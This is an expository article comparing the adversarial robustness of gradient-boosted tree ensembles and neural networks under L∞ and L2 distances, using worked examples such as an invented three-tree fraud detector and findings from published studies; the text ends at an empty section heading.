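# Adversarial robustness of gradient-boosted trees and neural networks under L∞ and L2 distances

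## What are boosted trees, and what counts as a small change to an input?

Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks are machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. They can classify a payment as fraudulent or legitimate, or a scanned digit as 2 or 6. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's classifications stay the same when someone deliberately makes small changes to an input. Researchers have studied it mostly in neural networks and mostly on images. They have paid much less attention to boosted trees, although these are a standard choice for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. The columns, called features, may differ in type, unit and range. Boosted trees have been strong competitors on tabular data since their invention more than two decades ago, according to *OmniTabBench* (2026). In *TabArena*, Erickson,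 Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks now catch up with boosted trees when they get more computing time and several of them are combined. On smaller datasets in the same benchmark, tabular foundation models did especially well. These are pretrained networks that predict new rows from labelled rows supplied along with them.

The comparison matters because boosted trees are widely used in fields where people have a reason to evade the model. Gradient boosting accounts for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that a sample of 13 banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring and fraud detection. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes tree ensembles as the strongest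 and most widely used option for detecting intrusions from network-traffic features. A fraudster, a loan applicant or an intruder can often adjust some of the model's inputs, and benefits if the adjustment works.

### From one tree to a sum of trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of threshold tests. Each branching point compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, to decide which branch the input follows. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a number called the leaf value. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same value, however close their features are to the thresholds. A tree with only one split is called a decision stump.

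A boosted model adds up the leaf values from many trees. Writing $f_t(x)$ for the value that tree $t$ gives to input $x$, the model's score is

$$F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_T(x),$$

and with two classes the sign of $F(x)$ decides between them. Here is an invented fraud detector with three trees, where a positive total means fraud.

| Tree | Test | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
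| 1 | Amount is €490 or more | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | Account is under 32 months old | +0.5 with 20 or more payments this month, +0.1 with fewer | −0.4 |
| 3 | 33 or more payments this month | +0.3 | −0.5 |

For a payment of €500 from a 30-month-old account with 35 payments this month, the trees give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The total is 1.6, and the model flags the payment. The distance of the score from zero, here 1.6, is called the functional margin. It is in units of score and doesn't measure how far the input would have to move to change the decision. Real ensembles are much larger. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, tested a boosted model of 1,000 trees, each up to four splits deep, on handwritten digits.

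Boosting builds the sum one tree at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the existing trees still make. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, set out the procedure behind a very common implementation. The algorithm starts by computing two numbers for every training example $i$ from the current score: $g_i$, the slope of the loss (the penalty for a wrong score), and $h_i$, its curvature. A new tree then grows from a single leaf, adding at each step the split that reduces the loss most. Each finished leaf gets the value

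$$w = -\frac{\sum g_i}{\sum h_i + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the training examples in that leaf and $\lambda$ is a constant that holds back extreme values. Suppose a leaf of the very first tree collects eight fraudulent and two legitimate payments, while the model still gives every payment even odds. With the usual logistic loss each fraudulent payment has $g = -0.5$, each legitimate one has $g = 0.5$, and all ten have $h = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 1$ the leaf value is 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. The algorithm then multiplies it by a small factor, say 0.1, before adding it to the score. This step, known as shrinkage, leaves room for later trees to improve the result.

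A random forest is also a collection of trees, but it averages trees trained independently, each on its own random sample of the data, so no tree corrects another. For the purpose of fooling a finished model, the two can be very similar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, treat both as sums of leaf values whose sign gives the class. In some other tree ensembles, each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) stresses that boosted trees instead add up their raw scores before choosing a class.

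A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its score varies continuously with the input. As the change to the input shrinks towards zero, so does the change in the score. A tree ensemble's score instead stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Chen and colleagues note that verification techniques for neural networks therefore do not apply directly to trees. A continuous score can still change steeply, so continuity alone does not make a network hard to fool.

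### Adversarial examples and distances

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls producing such inputs against a model already in use an evasion attack. The fraudster in the invented example could spend €480 instead of €500, wait until the account is 33 months old, and keep to 32 payments in the month. The three trees would then give −0.6, −0.4 and −0.5, which total −1.5, so the payment would go through.

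Whether that is a slight change depends on how one measures it, and euros, months and payments need a common scale first. Let €1,000, 100 months and 50 payments each count as 1. The change is then −0.02 in amount, +0.03 in account age and −0.06 in number of payments. Three distances are in common use:

- The L0 distance is the number of features changed, here 3.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squared feature changes: √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.07.
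- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.06.

An attacker who minimises L0 tries to change as few features as possible, by any amount, while one who minimises L∞ can change every feature a little.

The meaning of an L∞ or L2 distance depends on how the features are scaled. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.2 is a fifth of the feature's whole range. Zaro takes logarithms of the network-traffic features and standardises them, and on that scale an L∞ change of 0.2 is enough to roughly double a typical feature.

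Saying that an input has changed "slightly" also assumes that the correct answer has not changed. A person can look at an altered picture of a 2 and confirm that it is still a 2, but can't check a row of payment data that way. A large enough change to the row makes it describe a different payment, which may be legitimate.

Real attackers may not minimise any of these distances. NIST describes a manual review of 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The review found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. The smallest change that fools a model is therefore best read as a property of the model, a worst case that a well-informed attacker could reach.

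### Two ways to report robustness

A smaller change to the payment than the one above also changes the model's classification. Bringing the amount just under €490 and waiting until the account is 32 months old gives −0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is negative even with the number of payments unchanged. This change has an L∞ distance of 0.02 and an L2 distance of about 0.022. No shorter change works, so these are the payment's minimal adversarial distances, the distances to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. Researchers often report robustness as the average or median of this distance over many test inputs.

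The other way is to fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance an attacker may move an input. The robust test error is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within ε. A lower robust test error is better, unlike minimal distances, where higher is better.

The two are summaries of the same list of distances, and they can disagree. Suppose two models classify the same five test inputs correctly, with these invented minimal distances:

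| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Input 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Input 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Input 4 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Input 5 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Average distance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Median distance | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Robust test error at ε = 0.05 | 60% | 0% |
| Robust test error at ε = 0.2 | 60% | 100% |

Model A is twice as robust as model B on average, because its predictions on two inputs are very hard to flip. Model B is much more robust by the median and at the smaller budget, but model A is more robust at ε = 0.2. The rankings differ because each summary depends on different parts of the list.

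The ranking of real models can also change with the budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, under L∞ budgets. At ε = 1/255, a single step of brightness, a network trained on adversarial examples had a robust test error of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a robust loss function. At 4/255 the figures were 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 they were 92% and 73%. Results for the smallest budget alone would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other two. Of 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for just one budget.

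Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the robust test error at every ε, which they call a robustness curve. The curve contains all the information in the list of distances. If the model's ordinary mistakes enter the list at distance zero, the median is the ε at which the curve reaches 50%. Studies that report distances often leave those mistakes out, although robust test error always includes them. Kantchelian and colleagues, for instance, measured distances on 100 images that every model in their comparison classified correctly, so their medians don't reflect the models' accuracy.

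### Attacks and certificates

Computing the minimal distance by hand is quick for three small trees. For a large tree ensemble or a neural network, the computation can take exponentially long, so researchers often settle for a bound on the distance.

An exact attack finds the nearest adversarial example and proves that none is nearer, so its answer is correct up to numerical precision. A best-effort attack searches without that proof. Any adversarial example it returns is real, but a nearer one may exist. If such an attack on the invented detector returned the three-feature change, it would report an L∞ distance of 0.06, when the true value is 0.02. Any error of this kind makes the distance too large or the robust test error too low, so the model looks more robust than it is. An exact solver that runs out of time and returns the best example it has found also gives a best-effort result.

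A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. For the payment, it might prove that no change of up to 0.01 flips the prediction, and leave larger changes undecided. Over a whole test set, this gives a certified bound, a proved limit on how many inputs an attacker can flip within the budget. The bound may be too high but never too low, since an input without a proof counts as vulnerable even if no change within the budget can flip it.

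The gap between the certified bound and the exact error varies widely. Andriushchenko and Hein computed both the exact robust test error and a certified bound for ordinary boosted trees under L∞ budgets. For distinguishing two kinds of traffic sign, the exact error was 6.0% and the bound was 6.1%. For distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, the exact error was 89.6% and the bound was 100%, so no image could be certified as safe, although about one in ten was. Exact figures are rarer for neural networks. For one network on the full set of handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein quote an error of 7.95% from attacks and a certified bound of 19.32%, and the exact error could be anywhere in that range. The CIFAR-10 percentages from Risse and colleagues also come from attacks and are therefore minimums.

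A comparison between model families can mix exact and best-effort attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues ran an exact attack on their tree ensembles but had to use best-effort attacks based on gradients (the slopes of the score) on their neural network. The distances for the trees are therefore the smallest possible, while those for the network may be too large by an amount the experiment can't measure. Any lead the network shows over the trees could be partly due to this.

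## Why can a tiny change flip a boosted tree ensemble, and how does that differ from a neural network?

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Together, the thresholds of all the trees divide the input space into boxes, and the score is constant within each box.

You therefore can't tell from the size of the score how close an input is to the decision boundary. Suppose a model has ten features that range from 0 to 1, with one stump for each. Each stump adds 0.1 to the score if its feature is below 0.05 and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. An input with all ten features at 0.03 gets a score of 1.0, the highest this model can give. Raising six of the features by 0.02, to 0.05, flips six stumps and changes the score to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This change has an L∞ distance of 0.02 and an L2 distance of √(6 × 0.02²), or about 0.049. Raising only five features by 0.02 would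 bring the score to zero, and raising all ten by 0.019 would leave it at 1.0.

An input's score and its distance from the decision boundary can vary independently. If the thresholds were at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same input would still score 1.0, but an attacker would have to raise six features by 0.47. If the thresholds stayed at 0.05 and each stump added or subtracted 1 instead of 0.1, the score would be 10 and the L∞ distance would still be 0.02.

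### Why ordinary boosting leaves thresholds close to the data

Boosting adds trees to improve the score. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the true class, and $yF(x)$, the functional margin, is positive when the model is right. Adding a second copy of the ten stumps would raise the score of the example input from 1.0 to 2.0 and cut its loss from 0.37 to 0.14 without moving any thresholds. Real boosting can do something very similar, since later trees can split on the same features at the same thresholds.

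The training loss also doesn't determine the exact position of a threshold. Suppose that in the training data, one class never has a value above 0.04 on some feature, and the other never has one below 0.60. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.32 then split the training examples identically and give the same loss. But an input at 0.03 is 0.02 away from the first threshold and 0.29 away from the second. Some implementations place the threshold halfway between neighbouring training values, which would give the safer 0.32 here. This helps much less when the data contain values in between.

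Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1. Almost all the thresholds of the ordinary model were very close to 0 or 1. A threshold just above 0 separates blank pixels from pixels with any ink, which is presumably useful for telling digits apart, but a tiny change to a blank pixel can cross it. A second model, which they trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, had most of its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a pixel at 0 or 1 must change by at least 0.3 to cross one of those.

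A histogram of thresholds doesn't show how many of them an attacker must cross to flip a prediction. The ordinary model's exact robust test error is 89.6% at ε = 0.3, so crossing enough of them is usually possible. Much smaller changes can also work. In Andriushchenko and Hein's displayed examples, several 2s and 6s flipped after a change of about 0.02. In a similar model for 1s and 5s, some digits flipped after a change of 0.004, a single step of brightness, while two others took more than 0.3. A best-effort attack found these changes, so even smaller ones may exist.

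Ordinary boosted trees are more fragile on some datasets than on others. The traffic-sign model with an exact robust test error of 6.0% was also trained in the ordinary way. It was tested with a much smaller perturbation budget, 8/255 or about 0.03, but some of the MNIST digits above flip with changes well below that.

### Combinations of leaves that the training data never reach

In the ten-stump example, suppose every training example of one class has all ten features below 0.05, and every example of the other class has all ten above it. The ten stumps have 1,024 possible combinations of leaves, but only two occur in the training data. The adversarial example has six features on one side of 0.05 and four on the other, so it reaches a combination of leaves that is absent from the training data.

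Real ensembles have far more combinations. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) counted the combinations that some input can reach in small XGBoost models of Californian house prices. With eight features and trees at most five splits deep, six trees gave 62,248 combinations and eight trees gave 385,214. The dataset has about 20,600 examples, so most of these combinations can't occur in it.

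Devos and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial examples exploit unusual combinations of leaves, and built a detector on that idea. For each new input, the detector finds the most similar correctly classified training example of the class that the model predicts. It then counts the trees in which the two reach different leaves, and treats a high count as suspicious. Overall, it did better than the four alternatives they tried, on boosted trees and on two kinds of random forest. This is good evidence that adversarial examples tend to reach unusual combinations of leaves, but weaker evidence that these combinations cause the errors, because the detector would work even if the two merely occurred together.

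Attacks on tree ensembles also tend to change the same few features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) used the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues to generate 10,000 adversarial examples each for a model of MNIST digits and a model of spam web pages. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. They then used early adversarial examples to identify the features that changed most often, and restricted later attacks to those features. Across ten datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble, the selected features made up 17% of the total on average. The restricted attacks succeeded in about 90% of the cases where an unrestricted attack could.

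Cascioli and colleagues suggest that some parts of an ensemble are disproportionately sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the score a lot. They measured distance only by L∞, which doesn't penalise an attacker for changing more features, so the measure alone is unlikely to explain why the changes are concentrated in so few features. The result may not hold for datasets with few features. All ten datasets had more than 25, and with fewer the restriction brought no consistent speedup.

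### Glitches

Crossing several thresholds in a row can make the score go back and forth. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study such cases, which they call glitches. In a glitch, three nearby inputs differ in a single feature, and the output drops from the first to the second and rises again at the third, or does the reverse. A glitch requires at least two thresholds on the same feature, one where the score falls and another where it rises.

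Chandra and colleagues give the example of an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant from measurements of its cells. One measurement describes how many indentations the cell outlines have, and more indentations usually point towards cancer. But when the other features are held at certain values, a tiny increase in this measurement makes the estimated likelihood of malignancy fall sharply and then jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this makes no medical sense. Chandra and colleagues found such glitches in almost every published tree ensemble they examined.

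Glitches are only a small part of the adversarial problem. Chandra and colleagues searched around 2,200 test inputs of one published model and found 258 cases where a small change flipped the prediction, but only 34 glitches. The ten-stump model has no glitches because its score can only fall as a feature rises, but it is still easy to fool.

Some of the 258 flips in the same experiment may be reasonable. In 35 of them, training examples of both classes lay within the small neighbourhood, so a real class boundary probably runs through it. In 137, just over half, the nearby training examples all had the same label, so the training data gave no sign that the model should change its answer. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to tell.

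### How small changes add up in a network

A neural network's score has no jumps, so something else must explain why small changes fool it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an influential early answer. They start with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. An attacker can raise every feature with a positive weight by ε and lower every feature with a negative weight by ε. The score then changes by

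$$\varepsilon \times m \times n,$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L∞ distance is still only ε, however many features there are. With an average weight of 0.1, a change of 0.02 per pixel shifts the score by 0.02 if there are ten pixels, and by 1.57 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary noise is much less harmful.

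Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural network designs behave almost linearly over short distances. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each feature, then takes the place of a linear model's weights. Their fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. The method would fail on a tree ensemble because the slope is zero inside every box.

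Later work has challenged the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose score is made up of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they should lie on the same one if the account were literally true. The path between them also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. This rules out strict linearity, but it may not rule out the basic mechanism, since small effects can still add up across many pieces if the slopes are similar.

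Tree ensembles show that a model can have adversarial examples without being linear. Kantchelian and colleagues make this point against Goodfellow's account, noting that boosted trees are extremely non-linear but were easier to fool in their digit experiment.

Effects add up across features in trees as well, but each feature contributes nothing until it reaches a threshold. The difference is easy to see with a linear model that gives the same scores as the ten stumps when all features are at 0.03 and when all are at 0.05:

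$$F(x) = 1 - 10 \times \big[(x_1 - 0.03) + \dots + (x_{10} - 0.03)\big].$$

| Increase in every feature | Score of the ten stumps | Score of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.020 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The linear model is easier to fool here because its prediction flips once the increase passes 0.01, half of what the stumps require. With slopes of 1 instead of 10, it would flip only past 0.1. Jumps alone therefore don't make trees more fragile than networks. Which model is more fragile depends on where the trees' thresholds are and how steep the network's slopes are.

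### From score to distance: the Lipschitz guarantee

For a model with limited slopes, the score does give some information about distance. A score $F$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le K \times \text{distance}(x, x')$$

for every pair of inputs. To flip a two-class prediction, the score has to move from $F(x)$ to zero, and it can't do so within a distance smaller than $|F(x)|/K$. The functional margin divided by $K$ is therefore a certificate.

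$K$ depends on the distance measure. For the linear model above, it is 100 for L∞ (the sum of the ten slopes) and about 31.6 for L2 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The score of 1.0 therefore guarantees a minimal distance of at least 0.01 in L∞ and about 0.032 in L2. These bounds equal the true minimal distances because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a network the slopes vary from place to place, so the true distance can be much larger than the guaranteed one.

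With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and $K$ limits how far the whole list of scores can move. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the L2 guarantee as the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}K$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the L∞ guarantee as the margin divided by $2K$ and proves that no better guarantee is possible from the margin and $K$ alone.

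Applying this to an ordinary network is harder. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks built from standard feed-forward layers always have a finite $K$, but training doesn't reveal its value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on $K$ that is usually far too high, so the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

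A large functional margin therefore doesn't show that an ordinary network is robust either. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2, which disappears within an L2 distance of about 0.07. For a network designed to have $K = 1$, the guaranteed distance on the same image is about 0.24. Training for larger margins doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because the slopes can grow along with the scores (*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, 2023). Boosting has the same weakness, since the score can double while the thresholds stay the same.

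By contrast, a tree ensemble has no finite $K$. In the ten-stump example, the score differs by 0.2 between an input whose first feature is exactly 0.05 and one whose first feature is just below. If the inputs are 0.001 apart, $K$ must be at least 200, and if they are a millionth apart, it must be at least 200,000. Because the inputs can be arbitrarily close, no finite $K$ is large enough. The same argument applies to any tree ensemble whose score is not constant everywhere.

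A guarantee for trees has to use the thresholds instead. In the example, no threshold lies within 0.02 of any feature, so an L∞ change smaller than 0.02 cannot affect the score. In a large ensemble, the nearest threshold is often very close and crossing it may hardly matter, so a useful guarantee also has to account for how much the leaf values can change.

Trees can be given a Lipschitz constant by changing the model. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. Brau and colleagues note that this works even if the original model has jumps, because a small change to the input changes the proportion of votes only slightly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 90% of noisy copies get the same one of two classes, no change with an L2 distance below about 0.13 can flip the majority. This guarantee applies to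 the vote, not to the original ensemble, and it holds only with high probability because the 90% is estimated from a sample. Each prediction also requires running the ensemble many times.

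## How does the choice between L∞ and L2 change the measured robustness?

An L∞ budget of ε lets an attacker move every feature by up to ε at once. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so moving one feature further leaves less for the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, point out that separate limits suit the structure of trees, where each split tests one feature. This makes some L∞ calculations easier, but the choice of distance also affects the measured robustness and can reverse the ranking of two models.

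### An inequality that holds for every classifier

Let δ be a change to an input with $d$ features. Its L2 length is at least as large as its largest single feature change, because the square of that change is one of the terms in the sum. It is at most √d times as large, because the sum has $d$ terms and none exceeds that square. So

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

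The same relation holds between the minimal adversarial distances of an input, $r_\infty$ and $r_2$. The L2-nearest adversarial example has length $r_2$, so none of its features changes by more than $r_2$, and $r_\infty$ can't be larger than that. The L∞-nearest adversarial example changes each feature by at most $r_\infty$, so its length is at most √d times $r_\infty$, and $r_2$ can't be larger than that. Hence

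$$r_\infty \le r_2 \le \sqrt{d}\; r_\infty.$$

The argument makes no assumption about the classifier, so it covers trees and networks alike. The two nearest examples may be different points.

If a single feature decides the output, $r_2$ and $r_\infty$ are equal, since changing any other feature has no effect. If all $d$ features make equal small contributions and the attacker must change every one, $r_2$ is $\sqrt{d}$ times $r_\infty$. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the inequality alone gives only a loose bound on one distance given the other.

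The ten-stump model lies between the two extremes. Its nearest adversarial example raises six of the ten features equally, so $r_2/r_\infty$ is √6, or about 2.4. More generally, if the L∞-nearest adversarial example changes $m$ features, $r_2$ is at most √m times $r_\infty$. The number of features it changes is therefore at least $(r_2/r_\infty)^2$.

### A linear model and a stump can swap places

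For a linear model with weights $w$, both distances have simple formulas. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the most damaging change of each kind. Under L∞, it is the change that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which shifts the score by ε times $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Under L2, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight, which shifts the score by ε times $\|w\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the weights. To flip the prediction, the shift has to use up the functional margin $|F(x)|$, so

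$$r_\infty = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

These are the Lipschitz guarantees for a linear model, and they are exact as long as no feature runs into a limit, such as a pixel's maximum brightness.

For a neural network, similar formulas hold approximately over short distances. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the best L∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the best L2 attack by about ε times the gradient's length. Both estimates have an error of order ε², so they can become much less accurate further from the input.

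The formulas also help interpret a result from the digit experiment of Kantchelian and colleagues. They trained one linear model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero, and another with a penalty on the squared weights. The first was much easier to fool, which they attribute to large weights concentrated on a few pixels. This explanation works for L2, because if two models have the same margin and the same $\|w\|_1$, the one with more concentrated weights has the larger $\|w\|_2$ and therefore the smaller L2 distance. But their L∞ distances are equal, so concentration alone can't make a model more fragile under L∞.

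This example compares a linear model that has 100 weights of 0.1 and a margin of 1 with a decision stump whose threshold is 0.3 from the input. The linear model has $\|w\|_1 = 10$ and $\|w\|_2 = 1$.

| | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Stump | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The stump is three times as robust as the linear model under L∞ and about a third as robust under L2. Both rankings are correct, because an attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.2 can fool only the linear model, while an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can fool only the stump.

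This suggests that boosted trees should compare worse with neural networks under L2 than under L∞, but not that they are more robust than neural networks under L∞. The ranking above reverses only because the stump's threshold is between 0.1 and 1 away. If it were 0.05 away, the stump would be the more fragile model under both distances. In the digit experiment of Kantchelian and colleagues, the tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool under every distance.

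The prediction also assumes that only a few features determine a tree ensemble's output. A single stump uses one feature, but a large ensemble may depend on many. Suppose an ensemble has 100 stumps, one per feature, all with the same leaf values and with thresholds equally far from the input. If every stump initially votes for the same class, the attacker has to flip 51 of them. The ratio of $r_2$ to $r_\infty$ is then √51, or about 7, not far below the linear model's 10.

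### How many features decide a real ensemble's output?

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives exact average distances under both L∞ and L2 for the same ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Dividing one average by the other shows where each model lies between the two extremes.

| Dataset | Features | Average L∞ distance | Average L2 distance | Ratio | Largest possible ratio (√d) |
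|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 784 | 0.065 | 0.183 | 2.8 | 28 |
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 3.1 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 3.8 | 28 |

On the three tabular datasets, the L2 distance is only slightly larger than the L∞ distance. On images, it is about three to four times as large, far below the limit of 28. Random forests have lower ratios on the same three image tasks, between 1.6 and 2.1. These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from averages, while the ratio can differ between inputs, and because the boosted trees' L∞ averages in the last two rows cover only 50 images.

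If the ratios for boosted trees on images are typical of individual inputs, the L∞-nearest adversarial examples change at least 8 to 14 pixels. They may change many more, because changing another pixel doesn't increase the L∞ distance unless that change is larger than all the others.

Wang and colleagues directly measured how often changing a single feature is enough to cause a misclassification. They trained ensembles of 20 stumps to withstand L∞ changes, then allowed an attacker to change one feature by any amount. The share of test inputs that the model already misclassified or could be made to misclassify was 100% on the diabetes data, 96% on breast cancer, 26% for distinguishing 2s from 6s, and 4.5% for distinguishing 1s from 5s. So changing one pixel is usually not enough on these image tasks, although each model is so small that it uses at most 20 of the 784 pixels.

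These results support the assumption that relatively few features matter, at least for the models tested. The prediction also requires networks to have higher ratios than trees. This is plausible for digits, because a linear model with equal weights on just a quarter of the pixels would have a ratio of 14. The distances for trees can't show whether real networks spread their sensitivity that widely.

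### Budgets in the two distances have no exchange rate

Any change with an L2 distance of at most ε also has an L∞ distance of at most ε, but the reverse is false. A model's robust test error at the same ε is therefore at least as high under L∞ as under L2. This is true of any model, so a higher error under L∞ isn't evidence that a model is particularly weak against L∞ changes.

Multiplying the L2 budget by √d overcorrects. For an MNIST digit, an L∞ budget of 0.3 would become an L2 budget of 8.4. An attacker could then turn 70 pixels from black to white, which may be enough to draw a different digit. This L2 budget allows every change that the L∞ budget allows and many others.

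An L∞ budget and an L2 budget can each allow changes that the other forbids. This is true of the budgets Wang and colleagues used for distinguishing 2s from 6s, which were 0.3 for L∞ and 0.8 for L2. An ensemble of stumps they trained for L∞ robustness had a robust test error of 8.7% under the L∞ budget. Under the L2 budget, they could only prove that the error was at most 85.5%. The L2 budget is enough to change seven pixels by 0.3 each, or one pixel by 0.8. Changing one pixel by 0.8 can cross thresholds that an L∞ attacker can't reach, so a model can be well protected against L∞ attacks but badly protected against L2 attacks.

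A smaller L2 budget would have given a lower error rate, so the two figures don't show that L2 attacks are more dangerous in general. Comparing two models is more informative when both are tested with the same distance measure and budget. Repeating the comparison under the other measure then shows whether the ranking changes.

### Changing the units changes the distances

A tree split depends only on the order of the values in a column. If a column is multiplied by ten and the model is refitted, the thresholds for that column also grow tenfold and every input still reaches the same leaf, though rounding can cause small differences. Taking logarithms also preserves the order, but it can move a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring training values. Rescaling can affect a neural network much more, because the scale of the inputs influences the training steps and may lead to a different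 classifier.

Switching from L∞ to L2 changes the measured distances even when the tree's predictions stay the same. For the €500 payment in the invented fraud detector, the nearest adversarial example has an amount just under €490 and an account age of 32 months. With amounts scaled so that €1,000 equals 1, this example is 0.02 from the original payment under L∞ and 0.022 under L2.

Suppose €100 counts as 1 instead. Reducing the amount is then a change of 0.10, so it is a smaller change to keep the amount, wait until the account is 32 months old and make 32 payments this month instead of 35. The score is then 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the payment goes through. The L∞ distance is 0.06 and the L2 distance is 0.063. The detector appears about three times as robust, although it classifies every payment as before.

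A budget of 0.3 is 30% of the range for pixels that run from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) standardise their columns, so their largest budget, also 0.3, means 0.3 standard deviations. They summarise robustness as the average accuracy over budgets up to that maximum, and warn that these averages are comparable only if the maximum is the same. *FraudBench* (2026) uses an L∞ budget of 0.1 on processed features, and we can't convert that budget into euros or months without knowing how each column was processed.

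Even when the preprocessing is known, the same budget can allow very different changes in different columns. If the largest payment in a dataset is €1 million and the amounts are scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is €100,000, which may be far more than most payments. For an account holder's age, the same 0.1 may be several years, and account holders can't change their age.

Columns with only a few possible values cause another problem. One of the datasets that Rajhans and Khawarev use describes web addresses through features with two or three values. If a column has equally many zeros and ones, its standard deviation is 0.5. A change of 0.3 standard deviations then turns a 0 into 0.15, which no real address can produce. The model may still respond to 0.15, depending on where its threshold is. If an attack has to keep such columns at 0 or 1, any change has an L∞ distance of 1, as Kantchelian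 and colleagues note. Changing one column then has the same L∞ distance as changing forty, whereas the L2 distances are 1 and about 6.3.

### L∞ and L2 attacks on tabular data

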